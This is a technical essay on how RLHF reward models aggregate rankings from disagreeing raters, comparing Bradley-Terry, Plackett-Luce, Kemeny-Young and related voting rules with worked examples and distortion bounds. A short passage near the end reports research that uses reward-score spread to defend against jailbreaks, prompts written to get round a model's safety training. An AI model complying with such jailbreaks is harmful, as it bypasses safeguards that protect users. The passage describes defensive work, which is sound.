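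If raters instead build their rankings by discarding the worst response first, the same calculation gives B a weight of 0.414 for being discarded, so B comes last. With normally distributed noise, the three responses tie. Reversing both rankings leaves the data unchanged, so under symmetric noise, negating every score gives an equally good fit. Because the log-likelihood is concave, the equal scores halfway between the original and negated scores fit at least as well.

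Neither rater ranked B last, which could justify putting it first, but neither ranked it first either, and the bottom-up model puts it last for that reason. Two raters are also weak evidence, since the fitted weights make their rankings only 6% more probable than equal weights would. With 100 raters on each side, the fitted weights would make the rankings about 330 times more probable. B's lead would then seem well established, even though the model predicts that about two-thirds of raters would submit one of the four orders that nobody chose.

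*Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) uses the same two rankings to illustrate an intermediate method, which splits each ranking into pairs but weights a comparison by 1/3 if it comes from the choice among three responses and by 1/2 if it comes from the choice between two. B's fitted weight is then 1.5 times that of A or C, close to the ratio of 1.41 from the full likelihood. This weighting also follows the rule for recovering true scores. Methods that all meet this standard can therefore give different rewards when raters have opposite tastes, so the standard doesn't help choose between them in that case.

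### Training the policy on rankings directly

Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model by solving the formula for the ideal policy, π_base · e^(β·r) up to a constant, for the reward:

r(x, y) = (1/β) · ln(π(y | x)/π_base(y | x)) + c(x).

The term c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. It cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on reward differences, and it cancels in the Plackett-Luce formula too. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, set out the steps that lead to the version for rankings. Its loss is the Plackett-Luce loss given above, except that sₖ is now (1/β) · ln(π/π_base) for the response in place k, which comes from the policy's own probabilities and not from a reward model. For two responses it reduces to the ordinary loss for direct preference optimisation. (Papers on the method usually write β for what is 1/β here.)

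The two opposite rankings show how much the choice of loss can affect the policy. If A, B and C start out equally likely and β = 10, the ideal policy under the Plackett-Luce loss is (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times as likely to produce B as it is to produce either A or C, which gives B a probability of 94% among the three. Under the pairwise loss, each response keeps a probability of one third.

Zhu, Steck and colleagues work on recommender systems, where a user typically likes several items and gives no order among them. The exact Plackett-Luce probability is then a sum over every possible order of the liked items. They replace it with a simpler formula that treats the liked items as drawn with replacement. If a user likes two of four equally good items, the exact probability is 1/6 and the simpler formula gives 1/8. The simpler value never exceeds the exact one, so the simpler loss is an upper bound on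 the exact loss, and reducing it lowers that bound. For a rater who marks two of four responses as good, the exact sum has only two terms, so a developer can compute it directly.

### A Plackett-Luce reward built on a rubric

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used the full Plackett-Luce likelihood to fit a reward that people can read. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 scoring criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them. A language model scored each response on every criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the 89 scores.

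The same language model produced the rankings by reading the constitution, picking the best response, and then repeatedly picking the best of the rest. Plackett-Luce assumes this top-down procedure, so the direction of elimination was known in advance. A developer could ask human raters to rank the same way, but their choices might still violate Plackett-Luce's other assumption, that the odds of choosing one response over another don't depend on which other responses are available.

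For each of three language models, Gaebler and colleagues fitted the weights to about 800 rankings of two to nine responses. They then changed selected weights, picked the highest-scoring response to each prompt and fine-tuned the language model on these responses. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering it on liberal ones made the models' answers more conservative, even on political topics left out of training.

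They also altered preferences between job recommendations so that more of them favoured gender stereotypes. Neural reward models trained on the altered pairs largely reproduced the bias, while the rubric-based reward passed on much less of it. The Plackett-Luce likelihood can't explain this difference, because each job prompt had only two responses, and with two responses it is identical to Bradley-Terry. The benefit came from limiting what the reward could depend on. Each fit used rankings from a single AI model, so it didn't pool rankings from different raters.

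## Which voting rule does each estimator apply?

Bradley-Terry training with a free score for each response gives the same order as the Borda voting rule, which ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win. The choice between Bradley-Terry and Kemeny-Young therefore also determines which response wins when a majority favours one but another is more widely acceptable.

### Bradley-Terry and Borda

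Suppose raters compare every pair of responses to a prompt equally often. Let P(y, z) be the share who prefer y to z, and let σ be the logistic function. Bradley-Terry training minimises

loss = −(sum over all y and z of P(y, z) · ln σ(r(y) − r(z))).

Raising the score r(y) slightly changes the part of the loss that involves y and z at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), the predicted share minus the actual one. At the minimum these differences add up to zero for every response y, so

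sum over z of P(y, z) = sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is y's Borda score multiplied by the number of its opponents. The right side is y's expected number of wins under the model. Adding 1/2 to both sides, as if y had also tied with itself, turns the right side into f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z. The function f is the same for every y and increases with t, so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

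The proof does not assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. Halpern and colleagues trace the balance of actual and expected wins to Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Bradley and Terry, and also Ford, rediscovered it, but all of them assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had generated the comparisons. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF in 2024.

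A penalty on large scores does not change the order of the responses. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that with this penalty, a response's actual win rate equals its expected win rate plus λ times its score, and this sum still increases with the score.

The 23 raters give C 25 wins, B 24 and A 20, so Bradley-Terry training ranks them C, B, A, with scores of about 0.29 for C and 0.23 for B when A's is zero. The model predicts that 51% of raters prefer C to B, but only 43% do. It overestimates C's share because C does much better against A than B does.

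The theorem covers only pairwise training. The Plackett-Luce likelihood for full rankings uses a different count, the number of choices a response wins. With three responses, this is the number of raters who don't put it last. Suppose ten raters rank A, B, C, ten rank C, B, A, and one ranks A, C, B. B loses a majority vote to both A and C by 11 to 10, and Borda and Kemeny-Young both put it last. But only one of the 21 raters puts B last, and Plackett-Luce ranks it first, with a weight of about 0.39, compared with 0.31 for A and 0.30 for C.

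### Two properties that fitted scores have

Noothigattu and colleagues test whether random utility models fitted to pairwise comparisons meet four requirements from voting theory. They allow any number of comparisons per pair, and their results cover models with normal noise as well as Bradley-Terry.

Pareto optimality requires that a response every rater prefers to another must score higher. Incomplete data requires a more careful definition. Suppose A beats B in all 100 of their comparisons, while B beats C once and C beats A once. A rule that scored the winner of every undisputed pair at least as high as the loser would have to give all three the same score. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore require A to score at least as high as B only when A wins most of its direct comparisons with B and has more wins and fewer losses than B against every other response. Maximum likelihood meets this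 condition because, if the fitted scores put B above A in such a case, swapping the two scores would make the data more probable, so the fitted scores could not have been the maximum likelihood estimate.

With complete rankings, the property follows from the Borda result. If every rater ranks response A above response B, then in each ranking A beats B and every response that B beats, so A has the higher Borda score. The guarantee requires that each response's score can vary independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that a linear reward model can violate the property, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that some richer models can too.

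Monotonicity requires that extra comparisons won by A over B raise A and lower B relative to every other response. For three responses, the proof fixes A's score at zero. B's score cannot rise, since a higher score would fit the new comparisons worse and the old data no better. C's best score depends on B's because the two are compared with each other, so when B's score falls, C's falls or stays the same. A therefore gains on both. The step from B to C relies on the model's log-concavity. The proof for more responses is much longer because all the scores change at once.

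New comparisons can change the relative order of responses they don't include. In one simulated dataset with four responses, adding wins for B over C reversed the order of A and D.

### Two properties that they lack

Pairwise majority consistency requires that when the majority preferences form a ranking, the method returns it. Noothigattu and colleagues give a dataset in which A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 10 to 1. The majorities form the ranking A, B, C, but Bradley-Terry ranks B first, with scores of 0 for A, 0.32 for B and −1.26 for C, because B's large margin over C raises its score above A's.

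Ge and colleagues write that this result depends strongly on the unequal numbers of comparisons. However, the example also works with equal numbers. If each pair is scaled to 55 comparisons, the results are 33 to 22, 33 to 22 and 50 to 5, so B has 72 wins and A has 66.

The Borda result also lets us calculate how often Bradley-Terry contradicts the majority ranking of three responses. Let u, v and w be the amounts by which the majorities for A over B, A over C and B over C exceed one half. B overtakes A when w > 2u + v, and C overtakes B when u > 2w + v. If every combination of majorities is equally likely, each case has probability 1/12, so the total is one in six. Noothigattu and colleagues found 16.6% by simulation, and 17.8% with normal noise. Real raters don't produce all combinations equally often, so the rate in practice could be quite different.

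Separability requires that if A scores above C in each of two datasets, it also scores above C when they are merged. In the first dataset of the counterexample, A beats C by 6 to 4 and C beats B by 100 to 1. In the second, A again beats C by 6 to 4, and B beats A by 100 to 1. The fit to each dataset puts A slightly above C. In the merged data, C almost always beats B and B almost always beats A, so C scores far above A. Noothigattu and colleagues regard this behaviour as sensible, which seems right because neither dataset alone contains both of those lopsided results.

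Bradley-Terry can fail this way only when a dataset compares some pairs of responses more often than others. If each dataset covers every pair equally often, a response with more wins than another in both datasets also has more wins in total. With normal noise, the failure can occur even when the counts are equal, and it does in about 1.5% of simulated pairs of such datasets with three responses.

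### Kemeny-Young on the same tests

The swap argument works for Kemeny-Young too. Suppose everyone prefers A to B but an order puts B above A. Swapping them gains every rater's agreement on that pair. It loses no agreement overall on the responses in between, because any rater who puts B above such a response also puts A above it. Monotonicity for a pair A and B follows directly, because an extra win for A over B adds one agreement to every order with A above B and none to the others. When the majorities form a ranking, that ranking contradicts no majority, so it has the fewest disagreements and Kemeny-Young returns it.

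Kemeny-Young does worse than Bradley-Terry on separability, even with complete rankings. Suppose that in one group, five raters rank A, C, B, four rank C, B, A and four rank B, A, C. Kemeny-Young returns A, C, B. In another group, three raters rank C, A, B and two rank C, B, A, and it returns C, A, B. Both groups' results place A above B, but merging the groups gives C, B, A, which places B above A. The consistency that Young and Levenglick proved applies only when both groups return the same complete order.

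| Property, with complete rankings | Bradley-Terry on all pairs | Kemeny-Young |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity for the compared pair | Yes | Yes |
| Pairwise majority consistency | No | Yes |
| Separability | Yes | No |

The last two rows reflect a conflict. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that the only voting rules for rankings that satisfy separability are those that give points for positions, and none of these satisfies pairwise majority consistency.

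### Three raters against two

Kemeny-Young and Borda choose different winners in an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025). Three raters rank the options A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. Kemeny-Young returns A, B, C, which agrees with 11 of the 15 pairwise judgments. The best order with B first is B, A, C, which agrees with 10. Borda puts B first because B has seven pairwise wins, while A has six and C has two.

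| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise wins | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Bradley-Terry weight | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Plackett-Luce weight | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

The choice of estimator strongly affects the optimised policy. If A and B are equally likely before optimisation and β = 10, the ideal policy under the Bradley-Terry scores produces B about 21 times as often as A, even though three in five raters prefer A.

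Maura-Rivero and colleagues defend the majority's answer, A. They find it counterintuitive to train a model towards B when most raters put A first and A beats each alternative head to head. They add that C should be irrelevant. If A and B are the only responses, every method picks A by 3 to 2. Adding C, which every rater ranks below B, changes the Borda winner from A to B, although no rater has changed their preference between the two. Maura-Rivero and colleagues would replace the single score with a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses.

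In B's defence, no rater puts it last, while two put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support, which leads it to choose a compromise that no group strongly objects to. Suppose every rater values their first choice at 1, their last at 0 and the middle one at u. B's total value is 2 + 3u and A's is 3, so B is the better choice whenever u is above 1/3. The rankings don't measure u, but a developer who thinks it is usually above 1/3 has some reason to prefer B.

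A common criticism of such a rule is that it rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that when models feel like "the safe average", the cause may be partly the loss function and not only deliberate safety training.

If C is substantially different from B, the two raters who put it above A have added new information: they dislike A enough to prefer a third option as well. If C is a slightly worse version of B, they have only repeated that they prefer B to A, and counting the same opinion twice is a poor reason to overrule the majority. Neither Borda nor Bradley-Terry distinguishes these two cases.

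### A majority vote before training

When developers reduce several raters' labels for a pair to one majority label, P(y, z) in the loss becomes 1 or 0. The proof of the Borda result still holds, but the left side now counts the majorities that a response wins. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that ordering responses by this count is the Copeland rule. They call the method Copeland RLHF and prove that with complete rankings it satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. If a response beats every other by a majority, the method also ranks it first.

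A response that wins all its majorities has a finite score only if the developer adds a penalty. The penalty preserves the order of the responses but determines the gaps between their scores. For the five raters, the penalised scores of A, B and C are evenly spaced, so the 3 to 2 majority for A over B produces the same gap as the unanimous preference for B over C. *Joint Consistency* (2026), which compares ways to rank candidate answers, likewise notes that Copeland discards the size of preferences, while Bradley-Terry retains it.

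When majorities form a cycle, the reduced data can lose all information about how the responses rank. In the 23-rater example, each of the three responses wins one majority and loses one, so all three get the same score.

| Method | 23 raters | Five raters | 21 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny-Young | B, C, A | A, B, C | A, C, B |
| Bradley-Terry on all pairs | C, B, A | B, A, C | A, C, B |
| Plackett-Luce on full rankings | C, B, A | B, A, C | B, A, C |
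| Bradley-Terry on majority labels | Three-way tie | A, B, C | A, C, B |

Majority labels also weaken the statistical argument for the method. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that no noise model with independent, identical raters makes Copeland the maximum likelihood rule. The method still maximizes a likelihood, but it treats the majority labels as data when they are already the result of a vote.

### One rater for each pair

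Xiao and colleagues also ask why RLHF works well despite failing so many voting-theory requirements. They answer that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison, so every P(y, z) is already 0 or 1 and ordinary Bradley-Terry training coincides with Copeland. Training then recovers the ranking if the labels for a prompt form one, and it puts a response first if that response wins all its comparisons.

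The theorem is correct, but its "majority" for each pair is one person's label. Suppose the five raters represent a large population, and the developer asks one randomly chosen person about each pair. Everyone prefers B to C, so that label is certain. A has a 60% chance of beating B and a 60% chance of beating C. A therefore comes first 36% of the time and B comes first 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and the scores tie. A comes first less often than B, even though most of the population prefers A to each alternative.

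If a single rater instead labels all the pairs for a prompt by ranking its responses, as OpenAI's raters did for InstructGPT, training recovers that rater's ranking, which is little evidence of how anyone else would rank the responses.

When thousands of similar prompts each have one label, a reward model that treats them alike has to fit the average of those labels, which approaches the population's preference shares. Each prompt technically meets the theorem's condition, but the fitted model again applies something like the Borda rule. The theorem therefore explains little of RLHF's success where raters disagree.

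Xiao and colleagues acknowledge another limit. Pareto optimality, as they define it, fails when the three labels on a prompt form a cycle, because the responses tie even though the only label on each pair was undisputed.

### The mix of responses

A response's Borda score depends on which responses it is compared with. Halpern and colleagues give a general form of the theorem in which the two responses in a comparison are drawn independently from some distribution, usually the language model's own output. A response's Borda score is then its chance of beating a random draw from that distribution, where drawing the response itself counts as a tie.

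For the 23 raters, let a be A's share of the draws. Multiplied by 23, C's lead over B is

4a − 1.5(1 − a),

which is positive only if a is above 3/11, or about 27%. With equal shares C leads. If the model rarely writes responses like A, B leads, although every rater's ranking is the same.

Training itself can cause such a shift. If the developer starts with equal shares and optimises the policy on the scores above with β = 10, A's share falls to about 3%. If the developer then collects new comparisons from the updated model and fits a new reward model, B overtakes C. The raters' preferences haven't changed, but the first round of training has removed most of the A responses, which C was good at beating.

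Kemeny-Young also weighs pairs, but when every rater ranks all the responses to one prompt, each pair counts once per rater, regardless of how often the model would produce those responses. If the developer instead pools separate pairwise comparisons, pairs that appear more often count for more, which can change the resulting order.

Even this weighted Borda result does not apply when the pairs are not independent draws. A response that the developer mostly matched with weak opponents may win often without earning a high score, because Bradley-Terry accounts for the strength of its opponents. This is one advantage of Bradley-Terry over a plain win rate, and the Borda result does not show it because that result assumes a balanced design.

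### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicate responses can change the Borda order too. Suppose the 23 raters also see a near-copy of C, which they rank next to C, half of them above it and half below. B now wins 11 + 13 + 13 = 37 comparisons and C wins 15 + 10 + 11.5 = 36.5, so adding the copy of C moves B into first place. Adding a near-copy of B instead would also put B first.

Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a sufficiently similar response changes the existing scores by as little as one likes, and gives the new response almost the same score as the original. They prove that penalised Bradley-Terry training lacks this property. Their remedy gives each response y a weight w(y), the share of a chosen space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other response in the data. The new loss is

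−(sum over y and z of w(y) · w(z) · P(y, z) · ln σ(r(y) − r(z))) + (λ/2) · (sum over y of w(y) · r(y)²).

In the paper's example, responses at three corners of a unit square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A near-copy added beside the third corner takes most of that corner's weight. Together the two have a weight of 0.42, and the other responses have 0.34 and 0.24. In the 23-rater example, if C and its copy split C's original weight of one third, the weighted win rates put C ahead of B again.

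Procaccia and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write answers to "Describe Paris" and to play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, standard training gave the highest average reward to romance. After they added near-copies, art came first. The weighted loss gave roughly the same rewards both times. They designed the experiment to show the problem and don't claim to know how often it arises with real raters.

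The remedy depends on judging similarity well. Halpern and colleagues note that the weights are based on a choice of embedding, distance measure and space of possible responses. The proof also assumes that nearly identical responses have nearly identical win rates, but raters' preferences can violate this assumption. Suppose response C in the five-rater case is B with a typo, and every rater notices. With weights of 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C, A's weighted win rate is 0.55 and B's is 0.575. B still comes first because all five raters prefer it to C.

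Kemeny-Young handles that case correctly, since A beats both versions by a majority and stays on top. More generally, copies of a losing response can't displace a response that beats every other by a majority, if raters treat the copies alike when comparing them with the winner.

When majorities form a cycle, adding a near-copy of one response can change how Kemeny-Young ranks the others. Suppose four raters rank A, B, C, four rank B, C, A and five rank C, A, B. The margins are 5 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 5 for C over A. Kemeny-Young contradicts the majority with the smallest margin and returns C, A, B. Now add a near-copy of B. Putting C above both versions of B contradicts two majorities, whose margins total 6, while putting A above C contradicts one majority with a margin of 5. The new order is A, then the two versions of B, then C, so C falls from first to last.

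The same weights can fix this example. If each disagreement about y and z counts in proportion to w(y) · w(z), and the two versions of B split B's original weight, the margins return to their old proportions and Kemeny-Young again returns C, A, B. Unanimous preferences between near-copies do no harm here, because they affect only the order of the copies.

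## Do the fitted scores measure how strongly raters prefer a response?

Policy optimisation depends on the gaps between scores, and Azari Soufiani and colleagues argue that in a random utility model these gaps capture strength of preference. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' fitted scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the first. The gap therefore measures how consistently raters choose, and it measures strength of preference only if stronger preferences make choices more consistent.

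For a single rater, the fitted scores plausibly measure strength of preference. Suppose a rater compares y with z many times and picks y 60% of the time, but picks y over a third response 90% of the time. The gaps between the fitted scores are ln 1.5, or about 0.405, and ln 9, or about 2.20. The second difference probably matters more to that rater.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) write the chance that a person chooses y over z as σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). Here u is the person's utility, or how much they value a response, and η (β in the paper) is how sharply their choices respond to differences in utility. With enough repeated comparisons by one person, a Bradley-Terry fit would recover that person's utilities up to a constant. It directly estimates η times the utility gap, so comparing two people also requires assuming that they have the same η. Otherwise, a careless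 reader with strong views can look the same as a careful reader with mild ones.

### Three populations with the same gap

Reward-model data usually contain one judgment per rater for a pair of responses. Consider three populations in which 60% of the judgments favour y over z:

- All raters are identical, and each chooses y 60% of the time because the two responses are close.
- 60% of raters always choose y and 40% always choose z, and everyone's preference is equally strong.
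- 60% of raters always choose y but gain only 0.1 in utility from it, while the other 40% always choose z and would lose 1.0 by getting y.

Bradley-Terry training gives a score gap of 0.405 for all three populations. That gap predicts the 60% exactly, so no test of fit on this pair could tell the populations apart, however many raters the developer recruits. In the third population, replacing z with y changes average utility by 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 1.0 = −0.34, yet y gets the higher score. If the two responses start out equally likely and β = 10, the ideal policy produces y about 58 times as often as z.

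### Noisy choices carry information about strength

The third population loses so much because its raters choose without noise. Suppose instead that they have the same utilities but choose with some noise, following the formula above.

| Sharpness η | Chance that a majority rater picks y | Share of all choices for y | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 42% | −0.31 |
| 5 | 62% | 38% | −0.51 |
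| 10 | 73% | 44% | −0.25 |
| 20 | 88% | 53% | +0.11 |
| 50 | 99% | 60% | +0.39 |

When η is 1, the fitted gap is close to the true average difference of −0.34. Raters who barely prefer y often pick z by accident, while those who strongly prefer z pick it more reliably, so their stronger preference gets more weight. Above η ≈ 16, the majority picks y reliably enough to outvote the minority, even though its preference is small. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) makes the more general point that sharper choices follow the order of a rater's utilities more faithfully, but in the limit contain no information about how strong the preferences are.

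A developer collecting comparisons has good reason to want careful raters, because they make fewer mistakes about which response they prefer. But their comparisons are less informative about how strongly they prefer it.

### Why comparisons cannot identify average utility

Other link functions can have the same problem as the logistic. Let F be the link function, which turns a rater's utility gap into a probability of choosing y. The data give the average of F(gap) over raters, but average utility depends on the average gap. If F were linear, the average of F(gap) would determine the average gap. Gölz and colleagues cite a voting model of this kind, in which each person votes for an option with a probability equal to its utility for them. The number of votes is then an unbiased estimate of total utility.

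If F is curved, two populations can choose y over z equally often even though their average gaps differ. Take η = 5, and suppose half the raters gain 0.8 from y relative to z while the other half are indifferent. The share choosing y is (σ(4) + σ(0))/2, or 74%, and the average gain is 0.40. A population in which everyone gains 0.21 also chooses y 74% of the time, although its average gain is only about half as large.

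Halpern and colleagues state the general result in their survey that, even with only two responses, comparisons cannot reliably identify the one with the higher average utility unless the link is linear. If F curves anywhere, two raters with gaps on either side of that point have an average choice probability different from F at their average gap. A population of identical raters can therefore have the same choice probability as these two but a different average gap. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a related result by Shirali and colleagues, in which pooled RLHF differs from the average of individual choice probabilities by a term that depends on how spread out preferences are.

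### How much average utility can a method lose?

A method may still choose a fairly good response without knowing the average utilities. Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that the method obtains. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all raters have the same sharpness η. With one comparison per rater and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

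D = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

which is about η/2 when η is large.

D is the steepest slope of a rater's choice probability, η/4 at a utility gap of zero, divided by the average slope between gaps of 0 and 1, which is σ(η) − 1/2. Many raters with tiny preferences therefore affect the results up to D times as much, per unit of utility, as a few raters with large ones.

The proof uses this to construct a population of raters. With η = 5, suppose about 20% of raters value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 80% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Raters then split 50 to 50 on every pair of responses. No method can identify response a, because the data would look the same if any other response took its place. Yet its average utility is about 0.20, 2.5 times the others' average of about 0.08.

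For Bradley-Terry training without a KL penalty, which chooses the Borda winner, the proven limit is D². The proof compares both the winner and the best response with the field, meaning an average of the responses in the comparisons. The winner wins at least half its comparisons, so the field's average utility is at most D times the winner's. The winner also does at least as well against the field as the best response does, which implies

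best ≤ D · winner + (D − 1) · field,

where each word stands for an average utility. Substituting the first bound into the second gives best ≤ D² · winner.

| η | Chance of choosing correctly when utilities differ by 1 | Best possible guarantee, D | Proven limit for Bradley-Terry, D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

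For large η, the worst case for Bradley-Terry lies between about η and η²/4. Maximal lotteries, which return a probability distribution over responses, achieve the best possible guarantee. These are all worst cases, and an ordinary population may lose far less. Still, given these bounds, reading the scores as average utilities is nearly safe when choices are very noisy but may be misleading when choices are sharp.

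### When the policy must stay close to its starting point

A KL constraint can make the loss much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with η. We can illustrate the population in their proof with η = 10 and 1,000 raters. Of these, 999 value response a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, while one values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Average utility is about 0.1 for a and 0.001 for b, a ratio of about 100.

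Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins about 0.10% of those comparisons and a wins 0.06%, because the one unusual rater reliably chooses b. If c appears in the comparisons more than about 1,100 times as often as a or b, the fitted reward is higher for b than for a. This is harmless if the policy can choose c. But if the starting model almost never writes c, a policy that has to stay close to that model can choose only between a and b, and it chooses b.

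This example depends on a mismatch between the responses in the data and those the starting model produces. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) analyses RLHF with a cap on the size of rewards and finds that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly as η · B, where B limits the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. Without a mismatch, RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. A developer who collects comparisons of the current model's own responses therefore avoids the worst of the problem, although the basic loss of information remains.

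### What Kemeny-Young keeps

The Kemeny-Young ranking uses the majority margins and discards everything else about strength. In all three 60 to 40 populations, y beats z by 20 votes in every 100, and the method puts y first. The margin depends only on how many raters prefer each response, so it is the same whether the majority cares a great deal or hardly at all. The final order doesn't retain even the margins.

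Kemeny-Young can still have a better guarantee than Bradley-Terry. If one response beats every other by a majority, Kemeny-Young ranks it first. That response wins at least half of its direct comparisons with the best response, the one with the highest average utility, so the best response's average utility is at most D times its own. Bradley-Terry training may not rank such a response first, and its proven limit is D². The Kemeny-Young guarantee requires data on every pair and does not extend to majority cycles, where the top-ranked response may lose directly to the best one.

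Both guarantees rely on noise in raters' choices. Gölz and colleagues cite an older result that when raters always choose the response they prefer, Borda has infinite distortion, and so does every rule that always selects the majority winner. So I don't see strength of preference as a clear advantage for Plackett-Luce over Kemeny-Young when raters disagree. Plackett-Luce scores provide the numerical gaps that training needs, but those gaps measure how much raters agree.

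### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trace the problem to hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater received, and facts the rater knows that are not in the input.

They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

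Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 0.1 from information about the grant, while the other 20% gain 1.0. The average gain is 0.12, but 80% of comparisons favor the response without the information.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a probability distribution of scores for each response. If the distributions are normal, with means μ and standard deviations s, the chance that y beats z is

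Φ((μ_y − μ_z)/√(s_y² + s_z²)).

If a response wins about half its comparisons against both excellent and terrible responses, a wide distribution of scores fits it better than any single score. A wide distribution therefore suggests that something outside the data may be affecting the judgments. The method also includes an r² statistic, which measures how much of the variation the visible features explain.

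After a small test on synthetic data, the researchers applied the method to a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful and honest response in one part of the dataset, and responses that did not go along with harmful requests in the other. The researchers combined the two parts without giving the reward model the instruction behind each comparison. The distributional model identified the hidden context and showed greater uncertainty where the two goals conflicted.

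They then used the spread to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Many jailbreaks make helpfulness conflict with harmlessness, so the compliant response gets a wide distribution. When they penalised wide distributions, the reward model preferred jailbroken responses much less often.

That is good evidence that the method can detect two conflicting instructions. Raters with different values are a harder case, because the spread doesn't show whether they were careless or really disagreed. A penalty on spread can also hurt a minority. Even if the model estimated the Pell Grant utilities perfectly, their standard deviation would be 0.44, and subtracting that from their mean of 0.12 would give −0.32. The chatbot would again avoid mentioning the grant, this time because users disagree about it.

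### Asking raters for more

A more direct approach is to ask raters for numerical ratings. If the ratings were honest and on a common scale, an ordinary least-squares fit would converge to average utility, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show. In the Pell Grant example, it would recover the gain of 0.12. But people use rating scales differently, and a rater who wants more influence can exaggerate.

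A second comparison from each rater helps in a different way, by showing how much the probability of choosing y varies from person to person. One comparison per rater gives only the average probability. Suppose each rater could judge y against z twice, without remembering the first answer. The identical raters who choose y 60% of the time would give the same answer twice in 52% of cases (0.6² + 0.4²), while the raters with firm, opposite preferences would always do so.

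In practice the second question would be about a different pair. Halpern and colleagues describe two studies in which each rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response. One comparison per rater could not distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater were enough to identify the whole distribution of rater types. In another study they cite, asking raters for the best of three responses gave nearly complete identification.

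Asking raters about three responses at a time works because it shows which responses appeal to the same people. In the earlier example of short and long answers, the near-copy took first choices only from the other long answer. A full ranking already contains this information, but fitting one set of Plackett-Luce scores discards it.

The extra answers help only if the method uses each rater's answers jointly. Some methods give a response that loses to every other by a majority at most a 1/m chance of winning, where m is the number of responses. Gölz and colleagues prove that the lower limit of D still applies to any such method, even with two or more comparisons per rater. Borda and Kemeny-Young both meet this condition. Kemeny-Young never ranks such a response first, because moving it down would reduce the number of disagreements. Collecting full rankings therefore doesn't improve the best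 worst-case guarantee available to either method.

Response times may also indicate how strongly raters prefer a response, and developers can record them without asking raters anything extra. People tend to decide faster when one option is much better, so quick choices of z and slow choices of y could reveal the strong minority in the third population. Halpern and colleagues cite two studies that use response times this way. When raters compare language model responses, though, a slow choice may just mean that the responses were long or hard to check.

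### A separate set of scores for each group

A mixture model assumes that raters belong to several unobserved groups. With K groups, the probability of a ranking r is

P(r) = α₁P₁(r) + … + α_K P_K(r),

where αₖ is the share of raters in group k. Each Pₖ can be a Plackett-Luce model with its own scores or a Mallows model with its own central order.

In the earlier example, 100 raters rank the responses A, B, C and another 100 rank them C, B, A. A single Plackett-Luce model can give each of these rankings a probability of at most 0.17. A mixture of two groups can give each a probability of almost 0.5, which makes the dataset about 10⁹³ times as probable. The mixture also correctly describes the population as two groups with opposite tastes.

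Pairwise comparisons alone would not reveal those groups, because every pair splits evenly, just as it would if the 200 raters were spread equally over all six possible orders. Gölz and colleagues note that earlier research had already established this kind of ambiguity for mixtures of ranking models. Full rankings easily distinguish the two populations, so a developer who plans to fit a mixture should keep each full ranking instead of splitting it into pairs.

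A mixture model does not measure strength of preference either. When everyone in a group submits the same ranking, a penalty on large scores again has to determine the gaps between that group's Plackett-Luce scores. A Mallows mixture has no scores, and its parameter φ again measures consistency, meaning how closely a group's members agree with the central order.

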